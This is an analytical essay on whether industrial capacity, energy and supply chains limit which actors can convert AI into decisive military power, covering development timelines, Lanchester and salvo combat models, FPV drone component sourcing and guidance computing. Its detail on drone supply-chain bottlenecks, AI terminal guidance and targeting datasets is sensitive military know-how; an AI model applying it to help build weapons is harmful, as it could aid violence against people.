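# Do Industry, Energy and Manufacturing Limit Who Can Turn AI into Military Power?

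## The claim that AI becomes military power only through industry

An AI model is a large file of numbers and the software that runs it. A company can publish such a file, a government can buy access to one, and a thief can copy one. But somebody has to build each drone, missile, robot and power station out of materials and parts such as metal, explosives, motors and chips, and an armed force then has to learn to use them. Some analysts of AI and war expect decisive military power to stay with the United States, China and perhaps a few others, however widely the models spread, because few other countries have the factories. Others expect the country with the best AI to pull so far ahead that its rivals' factories stop mattering.

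An *AI holder* is any state, company, armed group or AI system that can run a highly capable model for its own purposes. *Model diffusion* is the spread of models to new holders by open release, sale, copying or theft. The *industrial filter* is the claim that a holder gains major military power from AI only if it also has enough industry, energy and military organisation.

### From a model to a fielded force

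Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes the usual process for developing a new weapon. Somebody sees a problem in battle and has an idea, researchers prove the science, engineers design and build a prototype, testers check that it works, and factories mass-produce it. The P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, went through this process when pilots reported poor range and performance at altitude and engineers fitted a different engine.

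In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines that AI has worked out how to make drone swarms fight superbly. He argues that people would still have to turn the idea into factories, production processes and a great many small policy decisions. The military would then face thousands more decisions before it could use the result.

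| Step | What a capable model does directly | What the step still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefield observation | Sorts images, signals and reports | Sensors, satellites, data links |
| Design | Drafts and simulates designs, writes control software | Computers and electricity |
| Laboratory work | Proposes materials and experiments, interprets results | Laboratories, instruments, samples |
| Testing | Plans trials, traces failures | Prototypes, wind tunnels, test ranges |
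| Mass production | Plans the line, schedules work, inspects parts | Factories, materials, power, skilled workers or robots |
| Delivery | Plans routes and stocks | Vehicles, ships, depots |
| Training and use | Guides weapons, advises commanders | Crews, units, spare parts, willing commanders |

Design gains the most from AI because nearly all of it happens on a computer. Testing gains much less, since a model can propose a new alloy, but a laboratory still has to make it and heat it to learn whether it withstands the heat. Militaries also can't safely skip trials to save time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI.

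AI also works inside the weapon itself. Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drones are small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, says in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that these drones now use AI to guide themselves over the last few hundred metres. A new pilot can learn the job in about half an hour.

The steps mostly happen one after another, which limits how much time faster thinking can save. A hypothetical missile programme might spend 24 months on design and analysis, 12 on test flights, and 24 on tooling and first production. If AI cut the design time to zero, the programme would still take 36 months instead of 60. It would be about 1.7 times as fast, the most that AI could achieve by speeding up design alone.

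Lavelle writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks. Weeks are believable for a software change to existing drones. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports product cycles of that length in Ukraine, where drone makers deal directly with front-line units. Weeks are less believable for a new aircraft. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk that militaries probably underestimate how soon AI will fly combat aircraft well, but may be right about how long a new aircraft takes to design and roll out.

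### What becomes scarce once intelligence is cheap

Lavelle argues that skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every step of this chain. If AGI makes intelligence abundant, it will provide less of an advantage, and the advantage will shift to whoever holds what remains scarce: laboratories, production lines, test ranges and networks that send back combat data.

Lavelle wants the US military to order large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons, so that manufacturers have a reason to keep flexible plants open, and to pay for this partly by spending less on maintaining old equipment. Lavelle also wants the military to build the capacity to make unmanned vehicles before the software to run them is good enough, and to connect every platform to low-orbit satellites, so that data from a two-hour flight or a two-week submarine patrol reaches an American data centre within seconds.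 Lavelle argues that an AI without such data would be solving the wrong problems.

The argument is persuasive about where bottlenecks will appear. It rests partly on the observation that general-purpose robots are still clumsy at factory work. That could change, and robots that build more robots and factories would ease the constraint at its source. The argument also leaves open how much industrial capacity the holder of the AI needs. One test range and a few workshops might be enough, or it might take the industrial base of a continent. Lavelle, who is concerned with American policy, gives no threshold. Global scarcity also doesn't mean scarcity for every buyer. Joshi notes that Ukraine's drone supply chain is still full of Chinese components, so a country without a factory can still get its products as long as the seller agrees.

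### When the scarcest input sets the limit

How tightly industry constrains an AI holder depends on whether other things can stand in for it.

Suppose every usable drone requires one airframe, one warhead, one guidance board and one slot in the workload of a trained crew. None of these can replace another. With monthly supplies of *A* airframes, *W* warheads, *B* boards and *C* crew slots, the number of drones a force can use is

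*Q* = min(*A*, *W*, *B*, *C*).

Suppose each drone needs one airframe, one warhead, one board and one crew slot, and a force has 10,000 airframes, 6,000 warheads, 20,000 boards and 9,000 crew slots. It can use 6,000 drones. Doubling the supply of boards or designing a better airframe would not raise that number. Doubling the warheads would raise it only to 9,000, because there would then be too few crews. Under this rule, an actor with superb AI but no explosives plant has no drone force.

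Other inputs can substitute for one another. If each drone hits its target with probability *p*, then *N* drones make about *N* × *p* hits, and a force can raise either number. Joshi gives a hit rate of 15 to 20% for average Ukrainian pilots and more than 80% for drones with AI guidance. These figures are rough, since they come from conversations with operators and from following the firms that make the systems. To make 2,000 hits, a force needs 10,000 drones at a 20% hit rate but only 2,500 at 80%, so the software replaces three quarters of the drones a factory would otherwise have to make.

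Once 2,500 drones are enough for 2,000 hits, perfect guidance would save only 500 more, because each hit takes at least one drone. Better AI can therefore substitute for production only up to a point, after which production sets the limit again.

A force can also swap one weapon for another. Horowitz recalls that even with full funding, the Pentagon could not get many more advanced anti-ship and cruise missiles, because the plants could not expand production quickly. Its answer was to buy cheaper, more autonomous systems that other firms could make. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think such systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. *The LLM Mirage (2026)* adds that what matters is how much each side loses relative to what it destroys, and that the size of an AI model is a poor guide to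 this ratio. The ratio determines how far a force can substitute one weapon for another in this way.

### A strong claim, a weak claim and the meaning of "decisive"

The strong form of the claim is that only the United States and China have the industry to turn AI into military power, and that this would remain true even if every AI company published its best model tomorrow. The weak form is that countries with more industry turn AI into military power sooner and on a larger scale, but that few countries are excluded for lack of industry.

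Both forms of the claim depend on what counts as decisive military capability. Here, *decisive military capability* means the ability to defeat or disarm a major rival without losing more than one is willing to lose. The ability to hurt a rival, or to deter one by threatening to hurt it, is not enough. North Korea has a minuscule economy, and Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons, but it has no means of disarming the United States. Victory over a weaker opponent does not meet the definition either. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but Azerbaijan was not fighting a major power.

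Ferguson's view is close to the strong form of the claim for decisive military capability and to the weak form for anything less. Ferguson names four determinants of military power in the age of AI and drones, leaving nuclear weapons aside: drone-manufacturing capacity, AI capability and infrastructure, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them all. Ferguson thinks superpower status will take investment on the scale of the Cold War nuclear complexes, and that only the United States and China look likely to reach it. But many second-tier powers could acquire significant AI-guided drone forces, because drone designs, explosives, chips and open models are already widely available.

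Russia's Lancet, a one-way attack drone, fits the same pattern. According to the Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Russia built it under sanctions, with limited access to advanced manufacturing, and used smuggled Western parts that included Nvidia computing modules. By mid-2024 Russia claimed that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, often equipment worth several million dollars. So a country outside the leading pair, cut off from many suppliers, fielded an AI-guided weapon that works. Russia did not win the war with the Lancet, however, and Ferguson judged that by June 2026 the country could no longer advance in Ukraine.

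The industrial limit is often confused with a limit on computing power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers the possibility that the most significant AI capabilities will require far more computing power than anyone has yet invested. Only the United States and perhaps China could then develop such systems, and other nations might risk military irrelevance. The industrial claim singles out the same two countries, but for a different reason. A limit on who can train a model no longer keeps others from using it once the model leaks or its owner releases it, whereas an industrial limit, if it is real, would still apply.

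### The view that a lead in AI is enough

Lavelle assumes that good AI will be common. If one country has far better AI than everyone else, intelligence is still the scarce good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view that starts from this premise the dominance doctrine. The paper describes the doctrine from its adherents' statements and does not defend it.

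Adherents argue that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer depends on the pace of human researchers, and even a small gap between the leader and the followers widens. Shortages of computing power or energy might slow the leader, but AI could ease those too, for instance by designing better chips and speeding up their production. In their view, the leader then uses its AI for weapons research and to run forces on a large scale. This eventually gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", a position from which it could neutralise any opponent with little loss to itself and stop others from catching up. Such an advantage goes well beyond decisive military capability, which concerns one major rival.

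*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, as a way to speed up every future military innovation. It suggests that the sole owner of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A state with what the paper calls "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, and a state with a "strategic monopoly" could cancel the deterrent as well.

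The capabilities that Amadori and colleagues list differ in how much they depend on factories. Cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and deception that makes battlefield information worthless, need computers and access to networks but little other industrial plant. Massive drone swarms and missile defences need a great deal of it. The list also includes the automation of industry itself, which would produce an explosion in manufacturing capacity. Many adherents therefore accept that AI becomes military power through industry, but deny that the industry has to exist beforehand.

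Much then depends on how long the lead lasts and how long the weapons take to build. If rivals catch up in six months and a new missile plant takes three years to build, the lead is gone before the plant produces its first missile. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's leading reasoning model within months, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Adherents of the doctrine answer that people did the research in this period, and that the gap will stop closing once AI does it.

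Critics of this claim can also point out that fast research devalues what rivals have already built. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI that makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The science needed to detect America's twelve new missile submarines would then exist before the last of them first deployed. But somebody would still have to manufacture the sensors and lay them across an ocean.

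Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts both lines of reasoning under different conditions. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argues that if China obtains millions of advanced chips and matches American AI, its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. If China cannot get the chips, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable one. On this account, industry decides who leads when rivals have equally capable AI, so the dispute over whether industry limits military power is largely about whether rivals will reach that point.

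### What would count for and against each form

A country other than the United States or China would refute the strong form if it defeated or disarmed a major rival with the help of AI, whether it built or bought its weapons. So would an actor with AI but little industry if it disabled a major rival's forces by cyberattack for long enough to win. The strong form would gain support if several rich, mid-sized countries ran models as good as the American and Chinese ones for years, spent heavily, and still could not put together a force able to beat either country. The spread of AI-guided drones to dozens of armies is evidence against the strong form only if those drones provide decisive capability. Ukraine's success in stopping a much larger neighbour is impressive as denial, but Ukraine has not disarmed Russia.

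A useful test of the weak form compares countries that have similar models but different industrial bases. Countries with larger industrial bases should take less time to field a force after getting a model, and most of the slower countries should still field one eventually. If the slower countries never do, the strong form is closer to the truth. If countries with small industries field comparable forces just as fast, industry does not determine which countries are ahead. If countries with better AI repeatedly defeat countries with larger industrial bases, the evidence favours the dominance doctrine.

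Military organisation complicates all of these tests. The United States has the world's largest economy, and in Ferguson's account it lost its 2026 war with Iran because a rigid defence establishment had failed to build large AI-enabled drone forces. That counts heavily against a filter made of industry alone. But the filter also includes organisation, so its supporters can explain any rich country's failure after the event by saying it was badly organised. To make the claim testable, they would need to state in advance how many drones and air-defence missiles a country must produce each month, how much electricity it needs, and how many months it can take to get from a finished design to a unit that can fight with it.

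## When larger numbers beat better weapons

How many drones a country must produce depends on how far quality can make up for quantity. The size of a crewed air force depends on its supply of pilots as well as aircraft, and pilots take years to train. When AI does the flying, crews are no longer a constraint, so the number of aircraft a country can send up comes closer to the number it can build. Losses also become easier to bear, because a running production line can replace a drone much faster than an air force can replace an experienced squadron.

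The RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade between quantity and quality. In the past, a side that relied on numbers had to outspend a side with better weapons. RAND argues that robotics could let such a side field the larger force for less money. ScienceBlog's summary of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, explains that an autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, and that a force can store it for years like a missile.

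### Lanchester's square law

The argument uses a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the version for aimed fire. Two forces, Red and Green, fight until one is gone:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG*

d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

Here *R* and *G* are the numbers of Red and Green units remaining at time *t*. The effectiveness *g* is the number of Red units that one Green unit destroys per unit of time, and *r* is the number of Green units that one Red unit destroys in the same time. Each side therefore loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it.

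Multiplying the first equation by *rR* and the second by *gG* makes both right-hand sides equal to −*rgRG*. So *rR* d*R*/d*t* = *gG* d*G*/d*t*, and integrating gives

*rR*² − *gG*² = constant.

The quantities *rR*² and *gG*² are the two sides' fighting strengths. The side that starts stronger stays stronger, so it still has units when the other has none. Doubling each unit's effectiveness doubles a force's strength, but doubling the number of units quadruples it. This is because extra units add fire and also spread the enemy's fire over more targets, so each unit lasts longer.

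RAND's example sets 300 excellent autonomous fighters against 950 simpler ones, with each of the 300 rated nine times better in quality. Multiplying quality by the square of the number of aircraft gives the smaller force a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the larger force a strength of 950² = 902,500. The larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference (√92,500), so it loses about 646 aircraft while destroying all 300.

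The larger force therefore loses roughly two aircraft for each one it destroys, because its opponents' aircraft are nine times as good. ScienceBlog describes the 300 as killing nine enemies for each aircraft they lose, but under these equations they would do so only while the two sides had equal numbers. Against 950 opponents, they start at 2.8 kills per loss. The result is also close, since the break-even number is 900 and the 300 would win with a quality edge of slightly more than 10 to 1. ScienceBlog says the cheaper swarm wins "every time", which is true of the equations because they leave no room for chance, but not of air battles.

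RAND bases the 9-to-1 figure on fighter aircraft from 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven P-51D Mustang, so by the square law, three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have cancelled that advantage. RAND suggests that 9 to 1 is about the largest edge in lethality either side can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

Earlier RAND work makes that ceiling look low. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* gives figures from a RAND model of an air war over the Taiwan Strait, in which the advantage over Chinese aircraft was 27 to 1 for the American F-22, 4.6 to 1 for the F-15 and 2.6 to 1 for the F/A-18. Allowing for how often each type flew, the American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average almost five times as effective as the Chinese ones. MacKay shows that a mixed force's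 strength is the average effectiveness of its units times the square of their total number, so China could offset a fivefold average advantage with about 2.2 times as many aircraft. A model of one imagined war is weak evidence for a new ceiling, and nobody has measured the edge that a large lead in AI would give.

### What a price gap buys

RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter broadly similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A country could therefore buy 470 robotic fighters for the price of 100 J-20s. Under the square law, each J-20 would then have to be 4.7² ≈ 22 times as effective as a robotic fighter for the two forces to be evenly matched. If each J-20 were only 9 times as effective, three robotic fighters per J-20 would be enough to match the J-20 force, at 64% of the cost.

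In practice the saving would be smaller. The estimate compares a robot with a crewed aircraft, but in the 300-against-950 example both sides fly without pilots, so the better jets would also save the cost of a cockpit. The purchase price also leaves out missiles, fuel, runways and repairs, so spending the whole budget on airframes would be a mistake. MacKay considers a case in which the effectiveness of fighting units rises in proportion to the number of support units behind each of them, and finds that the strongest force puts half its units in support.

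Under the same law, an AI holder with good software but few factories would need much better drones than its rival. If it had one-tenth as many, each would have to be 100 times as effective to make up the difference. The AI guidance that raised hit rates in Ukraine from about 20% to 80% is a fourfold improvement, which offsets only a twofold disadvantage in numbers. Perfect guidance would be a fivefold improvement on the 20% rate, so the holder would still need a 20-fold improvement from other sources, perhaps from drones that survive longer, find targets faster or avoid redundant attacks on the same vehicle.

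### When extra units cannot all fight

The square law requires that every unit can see an enemy and shoot at it. Artillery often fires into an area where it knows there are targets but not where they are. Suppose Red fires at random into an area *A*<sub>G</sub> that holds *G* Green units, and Green fires into an area *A*<sub>R</sub> that holds *R* Red units. The denser the targets, the more often a shot hits something, so

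d*G*/d*t* = −*rRG*/*A*<sub>G</sub> and d*R*/d*t* = −*gGR*/*A*<sub>R</sub>.

Dividing one equation by the other removes *R* and *G* from the right-hand side, so the constant quantity is now (*r*/*A*<sub>G</sub>)*R* − (*g*/*A*<sub>R</sub>)*G*. Under this linear law, strength is proportional to numbers instead of their square, because a larger force also offers more targets. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that, as a result, a modest increase in numbers no longer makes up for poor fighting ability.

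If both sides in RAND's example spread over equal areas, the comparison becomes 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, and the side with 300 aircraft wins with about 194 left. A side that doubles the area it occupies halves the enemy's strength.

Numbers can lose their advantage even when all fire is aimed. Davis (2025) notes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that concentrating a force stops helping once there is no room for another unit to move and shoot. MacKay models a small, technically superior force that has targets everywhere, while its opponents get in each other's way and kill at a rate proportional only to the number of enemies left to shoot at. With RAND's numbers, the larger force falls from 950 to about 229 while the smaller falls from 300 to 150. If everybody can engage from then on, the smaller force wins with about 129 left.

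A better force may also be able to choose when to fight. If the 300 catch the 950 in two groups of 475, one after the other, they win with about 200 aircraft left. A force that fights in *N* equal parts has one-*N*th of the strength it would have if it fought together. A country is therefore at a disadvantage if it sends its drones into battle as they leave the factory. Ten monthly batches, each fighting alone, have one-tenth of the strength of a single stockpile of the same total size, provided the enemy gets no reinforcements.

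The basic equations leave out the reinforcements that real enemies receive. American air forces flew 559,617 effective combat sorties in Europe in 1944, up from 50,163 in 1943, while the German fighter force was declining. Me 262 pilots faced that growth as well as the Mustangs in the air on any one day.

### Drones that arrive in salvos

One-way drones also fit Lanchester's model badly because each one attacks only once, while a tank can keep firing until it is destroyed. Davis argues that drones behave more like missiles, which arrive in salvos and can be intercepted. He thinks the right model is the one the American naval researcher Wayne Hughes built for missile fights between warships. In that model, a force's losses equal the number of accurate missiles fired at it minus the number it intercepts, all divided by the number of hits needed to destroy one unit.

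If ten air-defence vehicles can each stop eight drones per attack, together they can stop 80. An attack by 100 drones would get 20 through, enough to destroy all ten vehicles if each is destroyed by two hits and the hits are evenly spread. If better software let each vehicle stop ten drones, they would stop all 100. Near the threshold, a 25% change in numbers or in quality decides the outcome, and neither is squared in the calculation. The cost of the interceptors then matters as much as how well they work.

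Hughes found that a weaker but dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one if it struck first with more missiles than the defences could stop. He had set out to show the opposite, that navies should concentrate their strength in fewer, more capable ships. Davis applies Hughes's finding to Ukraine, where massed troops within reach of drones quickly become targets. Forces therefore have to stay scattered until they have suppressed the enemy's sensors and drones. Concentrating as Lanchester recommends helps only in the short assault that follows, so the square law applies to only a small part of the battle.

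Cheap weapons can favour the side with larger numbers even when the square law does not apply. Davis estimates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs more than 130 times as much as an FPV drone. If only one drone in ten succeeds, 130 drones would still achieve 13 successes for the price of one missile.

Simulations of swarms show that the trade-off between weapon quality and numbers is not always smooth. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models a defending swarm against an attacking one. When the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a critical value, the attacking swarm becomes as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size. A defender in that position should buy longer-ranged weapons before buying more drones.

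*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) estimates how many drones are needed to protect a valuable target from a swarm of 50. Two versions of the model give 52 and 65 defenders when the attackers are stronger, and 37 and 30 when the defenders are stronger. A simpler version gave far lower estimates, but they were too low because destroyed defenders continued to drive the attackers away in that version.

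### Hiding, decoys and the limits of AI sensing

RAND's analysis of hiding and finding bears on the same equations, since a force can't aim at what it hasn't found. RAND expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because AI can help the hider as well as the finder. It can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than any human staff, but it can also plan deception. It could direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead and let the enemy see some real units to confuse it further. War on the Rocks had published the idea in 2019 under the name "fog of war machines".

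The square law gives a rough estimate of how much decoys help. If a force sends three convincing decoys with every real drone, and the enemy shoots at both alike, only a quarter of the enemy's shots are aimed at real drones. Cutting the enemy's effectiveness to a quarter helps as much as doubling the number of real drones. This helps a holder with few advanced factories if its decoys are easy to make, though a rival with more factories can make decoys too.

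RAND also points out that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This matters less than it sounds because the finder only needs a good enough answer to the case in front of it, and approximate methods often supply one. RAND's stronger point is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. If no sensor has detected the difference between a decoy and a missile launcher, better reasoning may not reveal it.

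Concealment can also mean that a different law applies to each side. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a mixed form known as the ambush model, in which the hidden side aims its fire while the exposed side shoots into the area where it thinks its enemy is. A small force in good cover can then hold off a much larger one.

### How well the laws fit real battles

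Lanchester's equations have a mixed record. Researchers have tried to fit them to Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and the 1943 tank battle of Kursk, but MacKay judges the fit not very good. MacKay doesn't find this surprising, because well-documented battles tend to be a series of small engagements rather than one continuous fight.

A more flexible approach lets the data choose the exponent. Each side's strength becomes its effectiveness times its numbers raised to the power α, where α = 2 is the square law and α = 1 is the linear law. MacKay reports an analysis of a range of battles by D. S. Hartley whose best fit implies α = 0.7. The choice makes an enormous difference to an AI holder with little industry:

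| | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents needed to match 300 aircraft with a 9-to-1 edge | 900 | 2,700 | about 6,900 |
| Quality edge that a 4.7-to-1 price gap offsets at equal spending | 22 | 4.7 | 3 |
| Quality edge needed with one-tenth of the rival's numbers | 100 | 10 | 5 |

With the lowest exponent, 0.7, a holder with one-tenth of its rival's drones needs only a fivefold edge, and the improvement in hit rates in Ukraine provides most of that. The square law is the assumption most favourable to the industrial filter, and the historical evidence for it is thin. But that evidence doesn't establish 0.7 either. Different battles give very different exponents, and MacKay considers such fits of little use for predicting any particular battle. The fits also come from wars between human forces, and networked drones that could find and attack targets all at once might follow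 the square law more closely than the armies at Kursk did.

### National resources and the outcomes of wars

Wars involve more than the exchange of losses, so we should also check whether countries with more resources win them. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley tested how well different measures of national resources predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the previous 200 years. The usual measures are gross ones, such as total GDP and an index that combines a country's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. Beckley argues that gross measures overrate poor, populous countries because these countries use much of their output to feed, police and protect their own people.

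Beckley instead multiplies GDP by GDP per person, as a rough measure of the resources left over. If two countries each have a GDP of $2 trillion, but one has 50 million people and the other has 500 million, the less populous country has ten times as much power by this measure.

This measure predicted the outcomes better than the gross measures did. Beckley also examined long rivalries in which one country led in gross resources and the other in net resources, including Britain and China from 1839 to 1911 and Germany and Russia from 1891 to 1917. Britain and Germany, which had more net resources, prevailed over their larger rivals.

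The result is evidence against measuring military potential by tonnes of steel or total output alone. But GDP per person also rises with technology, education and military skill, and any of these might be the real cause of victory, so the result doesn't show that surplus wealth wins wars by itself. Beckley's deduction for the cost of a population is also based on a world where people staff both the factories and the armies. If robots did most of that work, a poor and populous country could have far more left over for war than its GDP per person suggests.

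## Drone production and where the parts come from

Small attack drones are the easiest of the new weapons to build, so a country without the industry to make them has little hope of mass-producing missiles or robotic aircraft. An FPV drone has about ten main parts. A small workshop can assemble one, but getting the parts is much harder. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2024, and it now builds millions of drones a year.

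### Inside an FPV drone

Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* traces where Ukrainian manufacturers get each part. The institute, a military think-tank in Kyiv, polled 30 manufacturers in 2025 and held 13 long interviews. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, reports the share of each part that Ukrainian firms make. These shares are rough because they come from a study by Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues that relied on manufacturers' own estimates.

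| Part | Main sources | Made in Ukraine | How hard it is to change supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Ukraine, China | 85% | Easy, though carbon fibre comes from abroad |
| Motors | China, Ukraine | Up to 25% | Slow, and the magnets are still Chinese |
| Battery | Cells from China, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Packs, but no cells | Easy, at similar prices |
| Flight electronics | China, Europe, Japan | Up to 25% | Possible at a higher price, except for one chip |
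| Camera | China | Up to 25% of thermal cameras, almost no daytime ones | Easy for daytime cameras, hard for thermal ones |
| Radio | Ukraine, China, United States | 50–70%, but almost no digital video links | Easy for simple analogue sets, hard for digital chips |
| Guidance computer | Nvidia (United States) | No chips | Hard to make, but small enough to smuggle |
| Warhead | Ukrainian arms firms and workshops | – | Depends on the supply of explosives |

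The motors are the weakest point in the supply chain. An FPV drone usually has four, and each contains a ring of permanent magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. Ferrite magnets are cheap but far too weak for their weight. China refines 98% of the world's rare earths, the group of metals that includes neodymium, and makes more than 80% of neodymium magnets. The United States made almost none in 2024.

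A Ukrainian start-up, Motor-G, spent a year and a half developing drone motors and began mass production in December 2024. By late 2025 it was making nearly 100,000 motors a month, probably the largest output of any such plant in Europe. But Ukraine's target at the time was 400,000 drones a month, which would need 1.6 million motors. Motor-G also imports its magnets, copper wire and winding machines, largely from China.

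Batteries are less of a problem than they seem. Ukraine has no battery cell industry, but its firms assemble packs from Samsung or Taiwanese Molicel cells and sell them for $90 to $130, about the same price as foreign packs. China dominates the market for the small, fast-discharging cells that quadcopters use, but it isn't the only seller.

The flight controller is a circuit board that keeps the drone stable and carries out the pilot's commands. One Ukrainian model has a European processor, a Japanese motion sensor and a German pressure sensor. It also has a Chinese chip that overlays speed and battery level on the pilot's video, and no Western or Japanese firm makes a comparable specialised chip. Most of the bare boards come from China too.

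Replacing Chinese power transistors with Western ones would add about $24 to the cost of a four-motor drone. Snake Island Institute puts the price of a Chinese transistor at 20 to 30 cents and a Western one at $1 to $1.50, and the drone needs at least 24 of them, six for each motor. The institute calls the price of Western electronics prohibitive for mass production, but this increase is tolerable for a drone that costs several hundred dollars. Similar increases on every connector and regulator would add up, though.

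Drones use much the same daytime cameras as phones and cars, so many factories could supply these cameras. Thermal cameras, which drones need at night, are harder to replace because their lenses use germanium, and China produces more than 80% of it. By some estimates, about 90% of the thermal imagers sold in Ukraine are Chinese.

Many Ukrainian firms make simple radios and antennas. Some drones replace radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which the enemy can't jam. Ukrainian suppliers now produce spools of 25 to 30 km but import the fibre.

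Warheads need explosives, so drones compete for them with artillery shells. Six of the 30 firms in the poll made payloads of some kind.

### How little computing AI guidance needs

A pilot using AI guidance flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen. A small image-recognition model then finds the target in each camera frame, and the flight controller steers to keep it centred. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone can still finish the attack.

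A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 300 metres in ten seconds. In that time, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second gives the model 300 pictures. If the model needs 10 billion arithmetic operations per picture, it uses 300 billion a second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin boards, which are light enough for a drone to carry, can do tens of trillions a second.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, report that Ukraine uses such boards in large numbers. The models that run on them have millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), making them about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. The boards are roughly a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip.

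Gupta and Reddie argue more broadly that American policy wrongly judges an AI system's danger by how much computing went into it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose somebody trains a target-recognition model on 100,000 pictures, going through the set 100 times, and each picture takes 30 billion operations per pass. The total is 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and the order's threshold is more than 300 million times higher. Such a model mainly needs pictures of the right targets. Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset, is used to train models to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

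A country doesn't need access to the best AI to build guided drones, so limits on large training runs or data-centre chips won't stop it from building them. Guidance also won't remain an advantage for long. If both sides hit with 80% of their drones, the side with more drones is ahead again, so the spread of AI makes factories more important for this weapon.

The argument has two limits. First, guidance in the last seconds is only one use of AI. Larger models might help to design drones or to coordinate thousands of them, and Gupta and Reddie don't claim that computing power is irrelevant. Second, the boards depend on advanced chip factories. Russia has smuggled in enough Nvidia modules for its Lancets, but smuggling half a million a month would be much harder.

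### The billion-drone estimate

In *Factories First*, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) estimated that China's civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then make a billion armed drones annually without slowing the rest of the economy. They calculated that this would use less than 1% of China's assembly capacity, less than 5% of its battery output and a fraction of its circuit-board capacity. Martin Feldmann founded a manufacturing company, and Gene Keselman is a lecturer at MIT and a US Air Force officer.

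Feldmann and Keselman explain their estimate for the United States in more detail than their estimate for China. American car plants build about 10 million cars a year with 30,000 parts each, so they assemble 300 billion parts. A billion drones with ten parts each would need 10 billion. Feldmann and Keselman put this at about 1% of car-assembly capacity, but it is 3.3%. China builds roughly three times as many cars and also has a vast electronics industry, so their figure of less than 1% for China is believable.

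The estimate that a billion drones would need less than 5% of China's battery output is too low. At 250 watt-hours each, they would need 0.25 terawatt-hours of cells. That would be less than 5% of China's output only if China made more than 5 terawatt-hours a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the whole world's output at about 2 terawatt-hours a year. The drones would take an eighth of that, or about 15% of China's output if China makes 85% of the world's batteries, which is enough to affect makers of electric cars.

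If the magnets in each motor weigh 10 grams, four billion motors need 40,000 tonnes of magnets. China made about 300,000 tonnes in 2024, so it could supply that. Other countries would struggle, since they produce less than 80,000 tonnes between them. Feldmann and Keselman also leave propellers, radios, guidance computers and explosives out of their calculations. At half a kilogram of explosive per drone, a billion drones would need 500,000 tonnes.

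Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and that output had been doubling every 33 months. At that pace, annual output would take about 16 years, or almost six doublings, to reach a billion. They consider it plausible that output could double every 10 to 16 months after a sudden surge in demand, which would shorten the time to five to eight years.

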